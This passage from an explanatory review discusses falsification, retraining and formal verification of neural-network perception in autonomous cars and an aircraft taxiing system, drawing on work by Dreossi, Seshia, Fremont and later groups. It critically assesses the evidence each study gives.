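| 2 | about 14 hours | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 3 | about 26 hours | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 4 | stopped after more than 50 hours | – | – |

They call the growing difficulty "an informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance". This has some basis, because with uniform sampling the expected time to find a failure is inversely proportional to the share of pictures that fail. If each round collected about the same number of failures, the rise from 6 to 26 hours means that failures had become roughly four times rarer, falling from about 1 per cent of pictures to about 0.25 per cent. Precision on the ordinary test pictures also rose slightly, from 98.5 to 99.7 per cent, so the network's general performance had not suffered.

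The remaining failures were worse, though. In the third round, the search ran against a network that had been retrained twice, and the network's precision on the pictures the search found was 0.53, compared with 0.70 in the first round. These sets contain only failures, so the lower precision is compatible with failures becoming rarer. But search time measures only how often the network fails, and safety also depends on how badly it fails and what the car does next.

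Search time also depends on the method. The error table had already tripled the yield of uniform sampling, so where random search runs for 50 hours without finding a failure, a better sampler might find one much sooner. By the group's own figures, Halton sampling found 287 failures in 10,000 attempts, nearly three times as many as uniform sampling, yet it took an average of 92 seconds per failure, compared with 30 for uniform sampling. The paper does not explain the difference.

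The increasing effort needed to find failures is decent evidence that the network had improved on this generator's pictures. It is little evidence of how the network would perform on real roads, where a failure rate of 0.25 per cent would still mean 90 misread pictures an hour from a camera taking ten a second.

### The braking car after retraining

All these gains are in the network's scores. Seshia and colleagues tested whether retraining could eliminate failures of the whole system, using the simulated car that brakes for cows. They had trained the original network on 800 pictures and validated it on 200 others.

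They first tried a different training penalty, called hinge loss. If the network gives a confidence *p* to the right label and 1 − *p* to the wrong one, the penalty is

max(0, k + (1 − p) − p) = max(0, k + 1 − 2p)

A negative *k* forgives mistakes that the network makes with low confidence, so training concentrates on the confident ones. The networks' accuracy varied with *k* as follows:

| k | Accuracy on the original test pictures | Accuracy on counterexamples |
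|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 11% |
| −0.01 | 77% | 0% |
| −0.05 | 52% | 67% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 89% |
| −0.25 | 51% | 77% |

Seshia and colleagues tentatively conclude that a negative *k* improves accuracy on counterexamples but reduces it on ordinary pictures. The networks seem to have learned almost nothing, however. Guessing between two equally common labels gives 50 per cent accuracy. The paper also reports log-loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong answers. A network that always gives each label a probability of 50 per cent has a log-loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, and all five networks scored between 0.68 and 0.70 on both sets of pictures.

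This could happen because, when *p* is 0.5, the formula gives a penalty of max(0, *k*), which is zero for every *k* in the table. A network that is undecided about every picture therefore has a perfect training score, and training has no penalty left to reduce.

The high scores on counterexamples do not change this. They are all close to multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the set had only about nine pictures. That would also fit the original network's 95 per cent accuracy, since nine errors in 200 pictures is an error rate of 4.5 per cent. A network that gives nearly every picture the same label could get eight right if that label was correct for eight of them.

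In the main experiment, Seshia and colleagues added these misread pictures to the training set and trained one network with the usual cross-entropy loss and another with hinge loss, for 20 passes through the data. Both reached about 92 per cent accuracy on validation pictures. When they put the networks back into the car, it still hit the cow in the configurations that the search had found. It did so at a lower speed, because the retrained networks detected the cow earlier and the brakes came on sooner. The paper does not give the speeds.

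This example clearly shows that good network scores don't make a system safe, but it is a weak test of what retraining can achieve. The retraining used only about nine extra pictures, compared with the 750 that the group added for squeezeDet. The network had misread these pictures in an ordinary test, and the paper does not show that any of them came from a run that ended in a collision. Seshia and colleagues conclude only that retraining on some counterexamples may not remove them all. They suggest combining it with run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the machine as it operates and hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when danger is near.

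The lower speed at impact would matter a great deal in a real crash, but the requirement is only that the distance to the cow stay above zero. A collision at walking pace violates it just as one at full speed does. An engineer who wants the search to distinguish between them has to include the speed at impact in the specification.

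## How his work relates to the Verified AI agenda, and what proof would add

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry wrote the first version of the Verified AI agenda in 2016, as a white paper for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University. They revised it in 2017 and published an expanded version in *Communications of the ACM* in 2022. Dreossi's Berkeley papers take up several of the agenda's problems, and the later versions draw on his results, though he is not an author of any version.

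### The five challenges

Proving that a car is safe requires a model of its environment. Seshia and colleagues write that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define all the relevant variables. A model that lets other cars do anything produces too many false alarms to be useful. The group proposes finding assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee safety, and having the car check as it drives that these still hold. Dreossi and his co-authors made the more modest contribution of semantic feature spaces and the Scenic language, which let a tester state exactly which scenes a test covers. They did not model how people drive, which Seshia and colleagues were studying with volunteers in driving simulators.

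The second challenge is specification. The agenda advises specifying the behaviour of the whole system rather than the perception component. The 2017 braking paper cites the agenda for this problem, and Dreossi and colleagues describe their method as the first to address it systematically for learned perception. They also added the region of uncertainty, which works back from the requirement for the whole car to requirements for a component that nobody can specify directly. The 2022 version of the agenda recommends this approach.

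Learned components are also hard to model because they are large and may keep changing in response to new data. Dreossi dealt with the size by using simpler stand-ins, such as the imaginary networks that are always right or always wrong, but he did not deal with the changes. Each of his searches covers a fixed network, so a new search is needed after every round of retraining.

His largest contribution is to the fourth challenge, computational engines, meaning the algorithms that do the checking. Seshia and colleagues point out that even for hybrid systems with linear dynamics, no algorithm can always decide whether the system will reach a given state. Researchers must therefore either find restricted classes of system they can handle or accept methods that do not always give an answer. Seshia and colleagues consider falsification a promising method of the second kind and cite two of Dreossi's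 2017 papers as examples. His searches do not produce a probability that the system is safe.

The last challenge in the agenda, and perhaps the toughest by its account, is to design systems that are correct by construction. One proposal is to pair a learner with a falsifier that keeps supplying counterexamples. Dreossi's retraining loop works this way, but it does not guarantee a safe system in the end, and the simulated car still hit the cow. For autonomous driving, Seshia and colleagues expect correct-by-construction design to be "difficult, if not impossible". They recommend adding run-time assurance, and the agenda cites a 2017 paper on it by Ankush Desai, Dreossi and Seshia. This robotics paper combines run-time checks with model checking, an exhaustive exploration of a model's states. Dreossi's papers on perception include no such system.

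By 2022 the Verified AI agenda used Dreossi's braking car as its running example and listed VerifAI and Scenic as tools that implement its principles.

Dreossi and the Verified AI agenda therefore do not represent opposite views on proof. The abstract of the agenda's 2017 version defines the goal as systems that are "provably correct", but the introduction describes the goal only as "strong, ideally provable" assurance, and the 2022 version keeps this weaker wording. The agenda also counts simulation guided by a specification as formal verification. Dreossi and his co-authors chose to work on the part of the agenda that did not need a proof.

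### From falsification to proof

The conclusion of the 2017 braking paper briefly describes how its method could also produce a proof. A verifier would have to prove the car safe with each of the two imaginary networks, and engineers would need a systematic way to cover the whole region of uncertainty. Dreossi and colleagues leave the details to future work, but their definitions suggest these steps:

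1. Prove that the car meets its requirement from every setting in U⁺ when perception is perfect. Existing tools estimate this set by sampling, so they can miss a bad setting between two good ones.
2. Prove that the car also meets its requirement from every setting in U⁻ when perception is useless. Nobody then needs to examine the real network in those settings.
3. Divide the region of uncertainty into small pieces. For each piece, prove either that the network labels every possible picture correctly or that its errors do no harm.
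4. If neither proof succeeds, split the piece and try again.

The flickering-label problem is more serious in a proof than in a falsifier's search, because wrongly skipping a setting makes a proof invalid, while a search may just miss a bug. The verifier in step 2 should therefore allow for any sequence of right and wrong labels over time. Step 3 requires a definition of "every possible picture" of a scene. A renderer can provide one, but the proof then covers only rendered pictures.

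### Simulated failures on a real track

Other researchers meanwhile tried the toolkit on larger systems. Seshia and Daniel Fremont co-authored two such studies in 2020, neither of them with Dreossi.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether failures found in simulation recur with a real car. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test facility in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. VerifAI varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. The car's centre, which is 2.1 metres from its front bumper, had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2 per cent violated this requirement.

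The group picked seven cases and tested them 23 times on the track, using a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

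If the simulated results were unrelated to the real ones, a split this uneven between the failure cases and the rest would occur less than 1% of the time. But that calculation treats the runs as independent, and the eight failure runs repeat only two cases. In the unsafe run in the middle row, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian on the track, although in simulation it had stayed 5.85 metres away, further than in one of the bottom-row cases. A good robustness value can therefore be misleading when similar settings fail.

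The group tentatively traced four of the six unsafe runs to Apollo's planning software, which kept switching between yielding and overtaking. Another came from a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. The collision came from perception, which failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. This is good evidence for Dreossi's first position, because testing the perception network alone would have missed the causes of the other five.

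The track tests also show why a proof about a simulator may not hold for a car. Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four of the track runs using the pedestrian timings recorded during the tests. They compared the real and simulated paths with a metric that captures the worst deviation in position or timing, and found gaps of about 5 to 11 metres or seconds. If the gaps were small enough, the group could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the track. But these gaps were too large for a requirement of 2.5 metres, and the group concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough.

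### Retraining an aircraft's network

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues examined TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. Its neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the plane's distance and angle from the runway centreline. An ordinary controller then steers. In each 30-second run, the plane started up to 8 metres off the centreline and had to get within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there until the run ended.

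In about 4,000 random runs in a flight simulator, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55 per cent of the time. Plots of the results showed that it performed poorly in the early morning and at an intersection with another runway. It also performed erratically on clear afternoons, even though the light was good. The group suspected the plane's own shadow, and when they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

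They then replaced the network's estimates with the true values and repeated the failed runs. The plane met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures. This check uses the same idea as the always-right network in Dreossi's braking paper.

The group trained new networks on new sets of pictures, each the same size as the original set:

| Training pictures | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
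|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Varied scenes, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied scenes, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied pictures. Giving extra weight to the known trouble spots added a few points, but performance got worse along the rest of the runway.

A further experiment compared training on ordinary new pictures with training on pictures drawn from failures, which Dreossi's work on squeezeDet had not done. The group took the network that scored 82 per cent and continued its training with 20 per cent more pictures. Ordinary new pictures raised the score to 85 per cent. Pictures drawn from the failures that VerifAI had found left it at 82, and pictures of the intersection lowered it to 73. The experiment covered only one network and one task, but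 it suggests that some of the squeezeDet gain may have come from having more new scenes, whether or not the network failed on them. Fremont and colleagues say that the remaining 14 per cent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

### Putting a limit on perception errors

Ruling out failures like TaxiNet's requires a proof, and a proof requires a limit on the size of the perception errors. Researchers have recently obtained this limit in several ways.

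Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, assume it. Their car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing cross-wind. A neural network *f* receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's sideways position, *x* and *y*, and returns a change in sideways speed. An automatic verifier establishes that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

|f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

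The quantity 2x − y is where the car would be next if it kept drifting at the same rate, so the network has to cancel most of the drift. A second proof, in the proof assistant Agda, shows that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road in every run of the model, however long it drives. The proof assumes that the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. But only the controller is learned, and nobody knows how to guarantee such an error limit for a camera and a neural network in all conditions.

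Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, estimate the limit from data. In the simplest form of conformal prediction, a tester records *N* perception errors, sorts them by size and takes the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable chance of being wrong and the brackets mean "round up". With 99 errors and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. The next error will be no larger than this with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

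For a moving car, the limit must hold throughout a run. If the run has 50 moments, the simple solution is to require 99.9 per cent at each of them, which takes at least 999 recorded runs and usually gives a very loose limit. Geng and colleagues get tighter limits by setting a separate one for each region of the system's states, since a camera may blur more at high speed. They then use reachability analysis to enclose everywhere the machine could go with errors within those limits. They applied the method to a simple simulated car with a camera and to a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser sensing.

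This does include learned perception in the closed loop. The guarantee is that a new run stays inside the enclosure with a chosen probability, not in every case. It also assumes that the engineers know the machine's dynamics and controller, and that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. For example, recordings made only in the late morning could have given TaxiNet an error limit that failed once the plane's shadow came into view. Some earlier methods had no such guarantee. According to *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), one group replaced the vision system with a simpler approximation but checked the approximation's precision only by experiment.

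### Proving what happens between tests

A network's weights can also provide a limit. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small networks to steer a simulated car directly from camera pictures. At points along each road, they took one picture in clear conditions and another from the same position in fog, at night or in low sun. They then considered every blend of the two:

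x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), for all s from 0 to 1

Their verifier computes a range that the steering output cannot leave for any value of *s*. Covering every value is worthwhile because the error can be larger at an intermediate value than at full strength. For one network trained only on clear pictures, the average steering error was 69 per cent of the permitted limit in full fog but 101 per cent at *s* = 0.41. In low sun, it was 37 per cent at full strength and 187 per cent at *s* = 0.60.

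However, the proof covers the steering output, and its link to staying in the lane is much weaker. Ghalan and colleagues average the error over a whole lap, which on one road means 133 points about 1.6 seconds apart. An error of ten times the limit at two neighbouring points would add only 15 per cent of the limit to the average, but by their formula, an error that size lasting three seconds would take the car well out of its lane.

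The driving results also show that the limit does not reliably separate safe driving from unsafe driving. The network trained on clear pictures left its lane on every lap in full fog and full low sun, even though its average error at full strength was within the limit. The larger errors at intermediate strengths do not explain these failures, and the group has not yet driven the car at those strengths. The limit depends on a constant that the group fitted to laps on the other road, where the verifier's verdicts matched the driving results in every case.

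The method also assumes that blending two pictures approximates a weaker disturbance, but a half-strength blend may not look like light fog. All the pictures come from a simulator, the car always travels at 20 miles an hour, and the largest network has about 102,000 units.

### Combining proof with simulation

The group behind Scenic and VerifAI now uses proof to reduce testing. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that gives the probabilistic guarantee that falsification lacks. Fremont and Seshia are co-authors, but Dreossi is not.

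Their main example is another car with emergency braking. It measures the distance ahead with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. They assume that manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong. The group proved this with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

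The proof covers 35 per cent of the scenes, so all the simulation time can go to the other 65 per cent. After eight hours, the tool guarantees with 99.8 per cent confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of runs. Testing the whole system for the same time gives 91.55 per cent. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the figures are 99.81 per cent with proof and 99.61 per cent with testing alone, at 99.9 per cent confidence. The group wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time. The AI coding agent Claude Code wrote similarly complex proofs for the drone in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

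This is close to what Dreossi and colleagues proposed in 2017. Proof covers situations where the doubtful component cannot affect the result, and simulation covers the rest. But the braking guarantee still allows about one run in 18 to fail. It also assumes that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99 per cent of the time, so more sensor testing could not raise it above 99 per cent.

The braking example also leaves out the hardest part of Dreossi's problem, because its camera has no neural network. The simulator adds a small random error to the true distance, so it doesn't model failures like AlexNet missing a car in the middle of the road. The guarantee applies only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.
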